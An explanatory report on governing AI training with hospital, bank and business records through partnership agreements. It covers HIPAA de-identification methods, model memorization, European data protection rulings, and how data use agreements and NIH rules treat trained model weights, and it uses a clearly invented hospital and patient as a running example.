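# Governing AI training on hospital, financial and business records through partnership agreements

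## How private records reach a commercial model

Hospitals, banks and companies hold many records about the people they serve, and most of those records have never been on the public internet. AI developers who want to train on them usually get access through a partnership agreement, in which the institution lets the developer build a model from its records in exchange for something the institution lacks. *Academic Medical Centers Partner with Industry for Co-Development of Clinical AI* (Athni, 2026) describes this exchange at American teaching hospitals. The hospital provides de-identified patient data, clinicians' expertise and a place to test the product, and the company provides models, cloud computing and engineers.

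Institutions rely mainly on three instruments to govern such deals. One is the data use agreement, a contract in which the institution that holds the records states who may use them, for what, and under which safeguards. For AI training data, ASPE's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026), a report for the US health department, recommends agreements that specify the purpose, restrict redistribution, assign liability and limit how long the user may keep the data.

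A de-identification standard is a legal rule for when a record no longer readily identifies a person. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, offers two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 listed identifiers and must know of no remaining way to identify the person. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small.

In an ethics review, a committee weighs the risks to the people being studied before the research starts and decides whether the researchers must ask for their consent. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board.

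All three instruments took shape when an institution handed over a dataset, which it could count, lock away and demand back.

### From the ward to the product

Hospital doctors and nurses write notes on their patients in order to treat them, brief the next shift and bill for the work. Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, runs a data platform with 1.65 billion clinical notes on 15.2 million patients, according to Iversen (2026), in *Mayo Clinic and Mercy expand data collaboration*. That is about 109 notes per patient. At the same rate, a hospital that has treated a million patients would have more than a hundred million notes.

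A developer offers to license the notes. The ethics committee looks at the plan. The hospital's lawyers draft a data use agreement that allows the developer to build "clinical documentation tools" and gives it the notes for three years. The data office then runs software over the notes to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and the other listed identifiers. Free text makes this laborious, because a note has no column for names, and a daughter's phone number can turn up in the middle of a sentence about medication. When the data office has finished, the hospital sends the notes to the developer. (It could also have given the developer a login to a system where the notes stay.)

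The developer then trains its model, a neural network, which is a program made of many connected processing nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of one connection between nodes. During training, software gives the network part of a text, compares its prediction of what follows with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the weights encode patterns in clinical writing, such as which drug tends to follow which diagnosis or how a discharge summary ends. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model without having any of the notes.

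Pretraining is the first and longest round of training. Developers put billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. For instance, a developer might train a general model further on radiological images. Even a hundred million notes are too few to pretrain a leading model, so the developer in the example fine-tunes an existing one. This process produces several sets of weights, and NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, distinguishes the pretrained weights, the weights at intermediate checkpoints and the weights of fine-tuned versions. In this case, the hospital's notes would influence all of them except the pretrained weights.

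The developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers instead of publishing them for anyone to download, which would be an open-weight release. It sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send in text and receive the model's output. Two hundred other hospitals subscribe. When the three years are up, the developer deletes its copy of the notes, as the agreement requires, but keeps the weights, which the lawyers had overlooked. Two years later, a larger company buys the developer, along with the weights, and starts to fine-tune them for its own product.

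### Why nobody can look a patient up in a model

A database stores each patient's record at an address, so a clerk can look it up by number, print it, correct it, or delete it and confirm that it is gone. A model has no such entries for the notes it was trained on, because each note slightly changes a great many weights that are also changed by many other notes. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that a model need not keep a person's data as a discrete, addressable record, which makes it hard to honor a request for access, correction or erasure.

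Some of the notes may survive training, because models retain some of their training text closely enough to reproduce it. This is called memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) offers a definition that lawyers can use, under which a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) adds that extraction, meaning the act of drawing the text out, is only evidence of memorization, since nobody could extract a text unless the weights already encoded it. Memorization in this strict sense covers only copies, but the word is also used more loosely for any trace of a particular record that a tester can detect.

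If a patient asks whether the model contains her note, the developer cannot find out by inspecting the model. It can only prompt the model and study the output, and even if a hundred prompts turn up nothing, the next one might. A positive result needs checking too. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, note that language models can produce text very close to a real document that was never in their training data, so a tester has to compare the output with the training records. In the invented example, the developer has deleted those records, as it promised to. Only the hospital could still make the comparison, and it has no access to the model's weights.

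### Four arrangements

The hypothetical hospital sent its records out, which is the simplest arrangement and leaves the institution with the least control afterwards. Jawad Khan, an analytics executive at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio, complained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems sharpen tech contracts as data becomes an asset* that cloud services have much the same effect, because the partner gains control of the data regardless of the contract's terms.

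Some hospitals send their records in the same way to an intermediary that supplies developers. Truveta, an American data company with 30 member health systems, collects their records daily, then standardizes and de-identifies them, according to its *Continuously updated real world clinical data*. In May 2026, Truveta (2026) announced a collaboration with Knit Health, a startup that Berkeley researchers founded in 2025. Knit trains its model on Truveta's de-identified records of more than 130 million patients, which include clinical notes and images and are linked to insurance claims and data on deaths.

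Alternatively, the developer comes to the records. Khan now asks vendors, "Can you bring your technology or analytics to our data", and finds that more of them can. The developer works in a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where outsiders analyze records without taking them away. Mayo's platform works this way. On July 30, 2026, Mayo Clinic announced that de-identified records from Einstein Hospital Israelita in São Paulo had become available through its network, which has eight members in seven countries. Mayo says each member keeps control of its own data. Developers build and test their models inside the platform, according to ICT&health's *Mayo Clinic and Einstein Hospital Israelita expand data collaboration* (2026).

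Public money is also funding this approach. *Boston Children's, U of Utah land up to $42M for medical AI* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the hospital and the university won up to $42 million from ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, for a platform on which researchers can do AI work with scans that never leave the hospitals. A developer that wants to sell a model trained on such a system elsewhere still has to get the model's weights out.

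A hospital can also install a vendor's model on its own machines and fine-tune it on its own notes. Because the notes stay in the hospital, it may not de-identify them, and Tonekaboni and colleagues describe hospitals that fine-tune on identifiable records in this setting. In their hypothetical example, a doctor writes a patient's discharge note with a model fine-tuned on old discharge summaries, accepts a suggested ending, and so pastes another patient's name and a phone number into the chart. This is a disclosure even though few outsiders would ever see it, and the hospital must guard the model's weights as closely as its charts.

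In the last arrangement, a software vendor trains on whatever its customers put into the product, under its terms of service and often without a research partnership. This is the most likely route for a bank's customer correspondence or a firm's sales records, and hospitals encounter it too. Northwell Health, for example, has deployed Abridge's software across 28 hospitals to write notes from conversations between doctors and patients, Athni reports. Whether such a vendor may train on that data is a separate contractual question. Foley & Lardner's *Key Contractual Considerations for Health AI and Hospital Collaborations* (2023) told startups that machine learning falls outside the services a hospital contract defines, so they must negotiate for it. Donna Roach, chief information officer of University of Utah Health, has worked with its compliance and legal teams on whether companies may train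 language models on the health system's data, a question that goes beyond the standard HIPAA contract with vendors, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

Where a model is trained does not determine who ends up with its weights. In June 2026 Mayo Clinic and Microsoft announced that they were building a large healthcare model with Mayo's de-identified data. This is the closest real deal to the invented one. Mayo will own the model and deploy it first in its own clinics, and Microsoft plans to offer access to it through its cloud. If Microsoft sold that business, the buyer would not automatically get Mayo's model, a protection the invented hospital lacks.

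### Three things to control

Memorization is the danger that people usually think of. Suppose one of the invented hospital's million patients is a woman in her thirties with a rare metabolic disorder, who keeps bees and once collapsed at a county fair. The de-identification software removes her name and the date but leaves the beekeeping, which is not on any list of identifiers. Three years later, a doctor at a subscribing hospital asks the model for a sample admission note on that disorder and gets hers, nearly word for word. Anyone from her town would recognize her. A model can also expose a patient without reproducing any of the record. In membership inference, a tester who already has someone's record uses the model's responses to work out whether that record was in the training data. KC and colleagues observe that, for a model built on hospital data, a positive result reveals that the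 person was a patient there.

Later use is any use of the records, or of a model made from them, beyond the purpose for which the institution released them. In the example, the problem arises after the sale, when the buyer, which makes software for insurers, fine-tunes the model to estimate which applicants will be expensive to cover. No notes leak, and the buyer may never have had any. But the hospital agreed to documentation tools, and its patients heard about research, if they heard anything. Some of them now object. The hospital can leave their notes out of its next data release, but it cannot remove them from weights that another company owns. A panel on licensing contracts convened by the law firm Foley Hoag discussed "non-returnable data and models", according to Mondaq's *Critical Considerations for AI Model Licensing Agreements in Healthcare*.

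A model's behavior is what it predicts, recommends or leaves out in use, including for people whose records it was not trained on. Suppose that for years the invented hospital's doctors referred patients who spoke little English to specialists later than other patients. This was never a written policy, but the order of events in the notes shows it. The fine-tuned model learns the delay along with the rest of the hospital's referral patterns, and recommends later referrals for such patients at two hundred other hospitals. Removing names from the records does not prevent this, because the pattern does not depend on them. A developer could follow every restriction on what the records may be used for and whether they may be redistributed, and still release a model that repeats the delay.

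With some products, the customer is buying the behavior itself. Knit Health wants its model to guide referrals, discharge predictions and the assignment of care teams, and its chief executive, Jonathan Kolstad, says that "our model gets smarter every time a physician makes a decision." Knit also says that the model predicts which actions are most likely to succeed, which is more ambitious than imitation. How well it can do this depends on whether the records show which decisions turned out badly. When a patient is not referred, there is often no record of what the referral would have found.

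## What de-identification standards require and whether they cover a model

Before the hypothetical hospital sent its notes to the developer, its data office used software to remove names and numbers. This was legally the most important step in the deal, because HIPAA no longer covers notes that pass a de-identification test and doesn't require the developer to get anyone's permission to train on them. It therefore matters what the test requires and whether anyone could apply it to the trained weights.

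### One note through Safe Harbor

Section 164.514 of the federal health privacy regulations, published in the eCFR as *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, sets the test for de-identification. Its Safe Harbor method lists 18 identifiers that a hospital must remove. Twelve are numbers or addresses that a database usually keeps in their own columns: telephone, fax, email, Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, license, vehicle and device numbers, web addresses and internet addresses. The hospital must also remove names, full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. It must remove any place smaller than a state, though it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. It may keep only the year of any date, and it must merge all ages above 89 into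 one group. The last item covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The list also applies to the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

Suppose the beekeeper from the county fair has this discharge note, in which every name is invented:

> Maria Kessler, 34, of Harlan Creek, collapsed on August 16, 2023 at the Dunmore County Fair, where she was selling honey from her own hives. She has a rare disorder of fat metabolism and had skipped breakfast. Her glucose was 38 on arrival, and Dr. Osei gave her dextrose. Her sister Anna (555-0142) will stay with her this week. She works as a bookkeeper at Harlan Feed. She went home on August 18. Her record number is 4471902.

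Safe Harbor turns it into this:

> (Name), 34, of (place), collapsed in 2023 at the (place) County Fair, where she was selling honey from her own hives. She has a rare disorder of fat metabolism and had skipped breakfast. Glucose 38 on arrival. Dr. Osei gave dextrose. Sister (name) (phone) will stay with her this week. Works as a bookkeeper at (employer). Home (date). Record no. (number).

After the software has removed everything on the list, the record still describes a 34-year-old bookkeeper with a rare disorder who sells her own honey and collapsed at a county fair in 2023. Dr. Osei's name also remains. De-identification guidance from HHS, the US health department, confirms that hospitals need not remove the names of their own staff. Anyone can look up where Dr. Osei works and recover most of the location information that the software removed.

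Ambiguous details may stay as well. In one of the department's examples, an intake note contains the words "Newark, NJ" with no sign of whether the patient lives there, once saw a doctor there or had a car accident there. The hospital may keep the phrase, because it must remove a listed identifier only where someone can recognize it as one.

The honey does not clearly fall under the catch-all for unique characteristics. HHS's example of such a characteristic is the occupation "current President of State University", which fits one person at a time. Many people keep bees, and only the combination of bees, fair, year and disorder singles her out. A program that looks for identifiers one at a time will not flag that combination.

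Safe Harbor's other condition is that the hospital has no "actual knowledge" of a remaining way to identify the patient, which HHS reads narrowly as "clear and direct knowledge". In one of its examples, a hospital cannot treat a patient's record as de-identified because it knows the press reported that she gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once. By the same reasoning, if the county newspaper covered the collapse at the fair, whether the beekeeper's note passes depends on whether anyone in the data office saw the story.

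Researchers have published many ways of re-identifying people in data of this kind, and a hospital's lawyers may well know of them. In the department's view, knowing of these methods does not by itself amount to actual knowledge, because a hospital need not presume that everyone who receives its data has the researchers' skills.

Once the note passes, HIPAA no longer restricts who uses it or for what, and the hospital can share it without a data use agreement. The developer may train on the note, sell it, or train on it again in ten years for a different product. Other laws may still apply, but the three-year limit in the invented deal came only from the contract. HHS acknowledges that both of its de-identification methods leave a very small risk of identification.

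### Expert Determination and the limited data set

A hospital that wants to keep more detail can instead hire an expert to judge the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS does not require the expert to hold a particular degree or certificate, and it has not set a number for the "very small" risk that the rule allows.

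Under the process HHS describes, the expert considers how stable each feature of a record is, whether it also appears in a source that contains names, and how many people share it. A birth date never changes and appears in public registers, while a blood glucose reading varies and rarely leaves the hospital. The risk also depends on the cost of the named source. When HHS wrote its guidance, North Carolina gave away its voter registration list and Wisconsin charged more than $15,000 for its list, so the same records could be riskier to release in North Carolina.

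If the risk is too high, the expert can delete a value, make it coarser, or replace it with a random value close to the real one. HHS's worked example has four patients aged 15, 21, 36 and 91. The expert deletes their sex, groups their ages into "under 30" and "over 30", and drops the last digit of their ZIP codes. Every patient now matches at least one other on those features. Statisticians call this k-anonymity, here with k equal to 2. HHS does not prescribe a value for k.

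In the beekeeper's note, an expert would probably start with the fair, because it was a public event that few patients share. But no expert can read a hundred million notes. The guidance lets experts certify the method that produces a dataset, so in practice the expert would presumably study the software and a sample of its output. Some experts also put an expiry date on their findings, because computers improve and new sources of names appear. HHS treats expiry as a reason to review future releases, not as a loss of protection for data already sent out.

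Records in a limited data set remain protected health information. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier but may keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. The standard has no catch-all and no actual-knowledge condition. The hospital may share the data only for research, public health or health care operations, and only under a data use agreement in which the recipient promises, among other things, not to identify or contact the patients. The beekeeper's note would keep "Harlan Creek" and "August 16, 2023", which is enough for any of her neighbors to identify her, so her protection would depend on the recipient keeping its promise.

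Enforcement depends on who receives the limited data set. A hospital or insurer that receives the data and breaks the agreement also violates the rule. The section has no matching clause for a software company outside HIPAA. If the hospital that supplied the data knows of a pattern of violations by the company, it must try to end them, and if that fails, it must stop sending data and report the company to the department.

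### What a fixed list is good for

Safe Harbor can fail to protect particular patients, but removing the identifiers on its list makes ordinary records much harder to identify. According to estimates that HHS cites, the combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. The combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code, which is about what Safe Harbor leaves, is unique for roughly 0.04%. That is still more than 100,000 people, but a hospital can reach this level of protection without hiring a statistician.

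HHS describes Safe Harbor as a "simple method". A clerk can check whether a note still contains a phone number, but nobody can check in the same way whether the risk of re-identification is "very small". Safe Harbor therefore lets a small rural hospital join a study comparing two treatments, one of the uses HHS had in mind for de-identified data, without hiring an expert. If every release needed an expert, the hospitals that could pay for one would probably supply most of the data, and models would be trained mainly on their patients' records.

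However, those percentages cover only three columns in a table. A discharge note can contain many more facts about a person, and the estimates do not measure how many people share all of them.

A July 2026 ASPE report on a public repository of AI training datasets keeps the American methods and adds to them. Researchers at NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, prepared it with ASPE staff, and it is not an official position of the department. They recommend that anyone who contributes a dataset document the de-identification method used and supply a formal statistical evaluation of the risk of re-identification, so Safe Harbor alone would not be enough. They also propose two levels of access. Anyone could use low-risk de-identified data, but users would have to apply and sign a data use agreement for de-identified data that is still sensitive, such as records on rare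 diseases or with details of a particular facility. The beekeeper's note belongs in the second group, although HIPAA would allow the hospital to post it on the internet.

*Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026) proposes some limits on models as well as datasets. Users could not apply the data to clinical or regulatory decisions unless the resulting models had passed rigorous independent validation. Institutions would also have to explain how they told patients that their records would be used to train AI, which HIPAA does not require for de-identified data. The main weakness, acknowledged in the ASPE report, is that controlled access relies on recipients to be trustworthy and to report on themselves. Controlled access may also exclude smaller institutions that lack the resources to qualify.

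### Whether HIPAA covers weights and outputs

HHS first issued section 164.514 in 2000 and last amended it in 2013. The section has no provision on trained models, and how the section applies to a model depends on who trained it and on what data.

HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle identifiable records for them. The developer in the example trained on notes that had been de-identified under Safe Harbor and no longer counted as protected health information when it received them. It can therefore treat the weights as outside HIPAA too, regardless of what the model has memorized.

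HIPAA protects identifiable health information in any form or medium. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own identifiable notes and a member of staff can get a patient's name and diagnosis out with a prompt, the weights would seem to qualify, and a careful hospital will treat them as protected. If the hospital then wants to sell the model, it can't use Safe Harbor, which requires the removal of listed identifiers, because nobody can find and delete a phone number in a set of weights. Expert Determination fits better, since an expert could attack the model with prompts and estimate what an anticipated recipient would be able to extract. But an estimate made for customers who query the model through an API would not hold for a company that later bought the weights and could test them without limit. HHS similarly warns that the risk assessed for a dataset in one environment may not carry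 over to another.

The harder legal question is whether a hospital still meets Safe Harbor's actual-knowledge condition when notes that passed the standard turn up in a model's output. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that evidence of a model reproducing patient information, or letting someone link records to individuals, could cast doubt on whether it does. They add that it is legally uncertain how the condition applies to leakage through models.

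The HHS guidance can support either answer on whether evidence of memorization gives a hospital actual knowledge that patients could be identified. Under the guidance, general studies of re-identification do not give a hospital actual knowledge, and a general study of memorization looks much the same. But HHS also says that a hospital has actual knowledge if someone tells it that the recipient has an algorithm capable of identifying patients. If an auditor prompted the developer's model, got the beekeeper's note back nearly word for word and sent it to the hospital, that finding would be about the hospital's own data and would be difficult to treat as a general study.

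The four examples in the guidance all concern what a hospital knows when it prepares data for release. They do not cover notes released three years ago and since used to train a model. On a cautious reading, the hospital would have to clean its next release more thoroughly, but the existing model would stay on sale. The condition applies only to the hospital, so if the developer runs the same test and finds the same note, HIPAA does not oblige it to tell anyone. The condition is also easier to meet for a hospital that never looks for leaks.

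A model's outputs can become subject to HIPAA again when they reach a customer, because the law's definition of health information includes what a hospital receives as well as what it creates. If the model shows a subscribing hospital another patient's name and diagnosis, that text would seem to be protected health information from then on, even though the weights that produced it were not.

### The European test for data

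GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person and has no list of identifiers. Data is anonymous only if neither the institution that holds it nor an outsider could identify the person through the "means reasonably likely to be used". Regulators consider the cost and time involved, the other information available, and current technology. The law covers every sector, so a bank's letters from customers face the same test as a hospital's notes. The beekeeper's stripped note would very likely fail it, since a search for Dr. Osei and the local fair would take a few minutes.

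HIPAA and EU law treat coded records differently. Under HIPAA, a hospital may attach a code to each de-identified record to find the patient again later, as long as it does not derive the code from information about the patient or reveal how the code works. The records still count as de-identified. In Europe they are pseudonymized data, and they remain personal data for the hospital that holds the key. Whether they are also personal data for a recipient without the key was in dispute until the Court of Justice ruled on *EDPS v SRB* on September 4, 2025.

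The case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed and went into resolution in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body responsible, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments in pseudonymized form to Deloitte, the audit firm valuing their losses. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, upheld the complaint and found that Deloitte had received personal data. A lower court annulled that decision.

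According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymized data is not always personal data for everyone. If pseudonymization prevents a recipient from identifying the people concerned, the data is not personal for that recipient, which lawyers call the relative approach. The court nevertheless overturned the lower court's judgment, because an institution's duty to inform people arises when it collects their data, and identifiability must be judged from the institution's position at that time. The board that collected the data in this case should therefore have told the shareholders that Deloitte would receive it, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case has gone back to the lower court. It concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*,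 a law firm's commentary, notes that the ruling also bears on private companies because GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymization in the same way.

This means a European hospital must tell patients where their coded notes are going, even if the developer will never be able to identify them. It also gives the developer an argument that GDPR does not apply to the notes it holds. That argument is fairly strong for a table of blood results if the developer cannot get the key. It is weak for free text, because a note that mentions a patient sold honey at the fair could identify her without the key.

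Meanwhile, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in November 2025, as part of a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that under the amendment, data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", and Europe's national regulators joined in a common opinion against it.

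Member states also rejected the change. They announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that the position keeps the present definition and adds standards for pseudonymization and safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data for AI training. Talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments there in its *Ranking* (2026). On November 17, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned. The existing definition therefore remains in force.

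### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The board concluded that a model trained on personal data does not always fall outside the definition of personal data, and that regulators must judge case by case.

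Some models are clearly not anonymous, such as one that a developer fine-tunes on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. For other models, the board reasons that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects, and that it still relates to a person if someone can extract it. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. As with data, regulators must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used, and they should also consider that people the owner did not intend to have the model may gain access to it.

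If reasonable prompting can extract one patient's note, the claim that the model is anonymous fails, even if every other patient's data is safe. An output filter on the developer's API is not enough, because the assessment should also cover direct access to the weights. The board accepts that regulators may test a model available only to employees less strictly than one that anybody can use.

The developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators may look at whether it limited the personal data it collected, filtered the data before training, and used methods that reduce overfitting, a model's tendency to fit its training examples too closely. They may also look for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the model, and for tests of resistance to known attacks. None of these is decisive on its own. The opinion sets no figure for its central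 term, "insignificant", which is therefore as open to interpretation as the American "very small".

It is not clear how the opinion fits with the court's later ruling. The opinion covers only models trained on personal data. A developer that received coded records without the key might argue that the data was never personal in its hands, so the opinion does not cover its model. The ruling concerned comments that a consultant read, and does not resolve this question. Anyone who could extract information about an identifiable patient from the finished model would still have personal data, whatever the status of the training records.

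European law is easier to apply to a model's outputs than to the model itself. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that an output may be personal data even if it contains no name. In their hypothetical example, a company removes the identifiers from European brain scans and trains an image generator on them. A user then asks for a scan with slight motion blur and gets a near-copy of a real patient's scan. The company is the controller, meaning the organization that decides why and how to use the data, so it must have effective safeguards against this, whatever the contract under which it obtained the scans. The EU's AI Act also requires risk management for high-risk medical systems, but it sets no threshold for acceptable memorization.

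If a model is not anonymous, GDPR still applies when it changes hands. Suppose the invented deal had happened in Europe, the developer had trained on the notes unlawfully, and the weights still held personal data. Regulators should then look at whether the buyer had checked how the developer trained the model. HIPAA puts no such duty on the buyer if the notes had passed Safe Harbor.

If the developer shows that the model is anonymous, GDPR does not apply to running it. In the board's view, this holds even if the training was unlawful. The buyer could then fine-tune the model to predict which insurance applicants will be expensive. The model would also retain the pattern of delayed referrals for patients who speak little English, since that pattern identifies nobody. GDPR would apply again only when the buyer entered a particular applicant's details.

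## What data use agreements say about trained models

Once the hypothetical hospital's notes had been de-identified under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, only its contract limited what the developer could do with them. Any control the hospital has over the finished model must therefore come from that contract, and American law prescribes very little of its wording.

### The legal minimum

HIPAA requires a data use agreement only when a hospital shares a limited data set. If a contractor handles identifiable records on the hospital's behalf, the two need a business associate agreement instead. De-identified notes need neither, so the invented hospital's agreement was voluntary and its lawyers were free to choose the terms.

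For a limited data set, the regulation in the eCFR requires the agreement to set out the permitted uses and name who may use or receive the data. The agreement may not allow the recipient to do anything with the data that HIPAA would forbid the hospital to do. The recipient must promise to keep to the permitted uses, apply appropriate safeguards, report any other use it becomes aware of, hold its agents to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients.

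The legal minimum terms of a data use agreement for a limited data set do not include an end date. They also do not require the recipient to return or destroy the data, submit to an audit, pay for harm it causes, or agree on who will own what it makes. A hospital that used only these terms would let a developer keep the data forever.

All the required promises concern "the information", and the regulation does not address whether that includes a model trained on it. If the weights can reproduce a patient's note, selling them could be a disclosure that the agreement does not permit. Otherwise, the sale probably discloses nothing, and the hospital has no complaint under the required terms.

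### Vendors that handle identifiable records

A business associate, such as a company that turns recordings of consultations into notes for the hospital, must have a contract containing much the same promises as a data use agreement. HHS's sample contract, published in 2013, also requires the vendor to make its books available to the department and the hospital to be able to end the contract over a serious violation. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy all protected health information "if feasible", a qualification that also appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). A vendor that uses the records in a way its contract does not authorize is directly liable to civil and sometimes criminal penalties.

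These duties stop once the vendor has de-identified the records. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information*, a 2008 answer about organizations that exchange health records between providers, explains that de-identifying a record is a use of it, so the vendor may de-identify records only if the agreement authorizes it.

One sentence in the contract can therefore decide who may train on the records. Suppose the note-writing vendor has permission to de-identify the notes, runs Safe Harbor software over its copy, and trains a product on the result. When the hospital cancels, the vendor fully meets the destruction clause by deleting the identifiable notes, but it keeps the de-identified notes and the model. In its sample contract, HHS tells the parties to specify whether the vendor may de-identify the records, but suggests only as an option that they limit what the vendor does with them afterwards.

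A vendor without permission to de-identify the data would be training on identifiable notes. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care*, guidance from a law firm that advises AI companies, the vendor would need either authorization from the patients or a strong case that the training counts as the hospital's own health care operations. The firm also warns that if the sales agreement lets the vendor de-identify the data but the business associate agreement forbids it, the business associate agreement usually prevails.

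The hospital may also have a claim to the model if anyone can prompt a named patient's note out of the weights. HHS's sample clause covers protected health information that the vendor "still maintains in any form", and the hospital could argue that the weights are one of those forms. The vendor would reply that it has no feasible way to remove the note from the model.

### A university template and a research repository

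UW Medicine, a health system in Seattle, uses its *Data Use Agreement for Use with University of Washington Recipients* as the template for sharing patient data with other parts of its university. The terms go well beyond the legal minimum. The recipient may use the data only for the research purpose stated in the agreement, and needs another written agreement to use it for any other purpose or share it with a third party. The recipient must report unauthorized use within five working days, and UW Medicine may monitor and audit the recipient. At the end, the recipient must return or destroy the data.

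The recipient must also state that the data is the minimum the project needs. For a study of one drug, this limits the release to patients who took it. A model developer could honestly say it needs all the data, because language models generally improve with more text.

The template has one provision on AI, which requires a security review before UW Medicine shares patient data, even de-identified data, for use with a large language model or "AI algorithm". The lead researcher meets the heads of information security, health records and research computing to make sure the dataset will be secure. This is a sensible check on the project's computers, but it happens before there is a model to examine.

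UW Medicine's data use agreement template does not settle what happens to a trained model afterwards. UW Medicine keeps whatever rights it has "in the data". The template defines "Research Data" broadly enough to include software, so a model might count, but the destruction clause covers only "all data received from the Data Provider". The recipient did not receive the model from UW Medicine, so it can destroy everything it received and keep the weights.

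PhysioNet is an online repository that gives researchers access to MIMIC, a widely used collection of de-identified hospital records. Before downloading the records, researchers must complete training in research ethics and accept an agreement with ten clauses, none of which mentions models. They promise to use the data only for scientific research, to share access with nobody, to keep the data secure, and not to try to identify any person or institution. If they find a detail that might identify someone, they must report where it is. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the researcher's duties continue, and no clause requires researchers to destroy the data.

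PhysioNet's data use agreement does not mention trained models, but notices on its website do. *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) asks researchers to treat any model derived from the records as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the records. But the guideline is a news post about what researchers "should" do. If someone put a model's weights on a public website, PhysioNet would have to argue that the weights count as "restricted data" under the agreement.

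Researchers also send MIMIC records to commercial language models, for example to summarize them. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) treats sending records through an API as sharing them with a third party, which the agreement forbids. Rather confusingly, it then permits cloud services that do not retain the records, train on them or let their staff read them. PhysioNet strongly recommends running a model locally instead, and it warns that a service promising "zero data retention" may still keep records through internal logging and caching. It says it cannot verify what outside services do, so each researcher is responsible for compliance.

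### NIH counts the model as data

NIH, the US agency that funds medical research, holds genetic data from research participants in controlled-access repositories. Researchers apply by describing their project, and a committee decides whether to grant access. The researcher and the university then accept the NIH Data Use Certification, which gives them access for a year at a time. They may not share the data or any "Data Derivatives" without NIH's written approval, and may never sell either. When the project closes, they must destroy both, although the university may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data needed to meet record-keeping rules and support published results.

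The agreement's examples of derivatives are genetic datasets that researchers compute from the originals, but NIH can designate other kinds. On March 28, 2025, NIH announced in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) that it considers generative models developed from controlled-access data, "including model parameters", to be data derivatives. This applied the agreement's clauses about genetic data to model weights without changing its text. Researchers may still train generative models if NIH approves the use, but they may share them only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and must give them up when the project closes. Those who want to keep using a model can apply to renew the project.

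NIH restricted model sharing without requiring evidence that any particular model had memorized anyone's genome. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published two months later, explains that generative tools may memorize and leak their training data. It describes the restriction as a temporary pause and asks for techniques that would make sharing safe. The pause hinders research because outside researchers cannot test a model they are not allowed to have.

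NIH does not restrict commercial products that result from the knowledge gained in a project. Under the rule, a company could use a generative model to discover that a gene variant predicts a bad reaction to a drug and then sell a test for the variant, but it could not sell the model itself.

The rule covers only generative models trained on controlled-access human genomic data, and a model that only outputs a risk score for a disease may not count as generative. The standard terms that NIH issued in September 2025 for all its controlled-access repositories require researchers to destroy "all copies and versions of the dataset(s)" but do not mention derivatives. Under that wording alone, a researcher who trained a model on other controlled-access data, such as brain scans, could keep the model.

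Two later NIH documents neither fill the gap nor lift the pause. The controlled-access policy that NIH proposed in December 2025 specifies which kinds of data need protection but has no rule on generative models (NIH, 2025). NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) applies to people who use the data to build tools and infrastructure instead of doing research on it. It requires them to destroy derivatives and forbids them to sell any, but its examples of derivatives are again genetic datasets.

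### Eight clauses, applied to records and to weights

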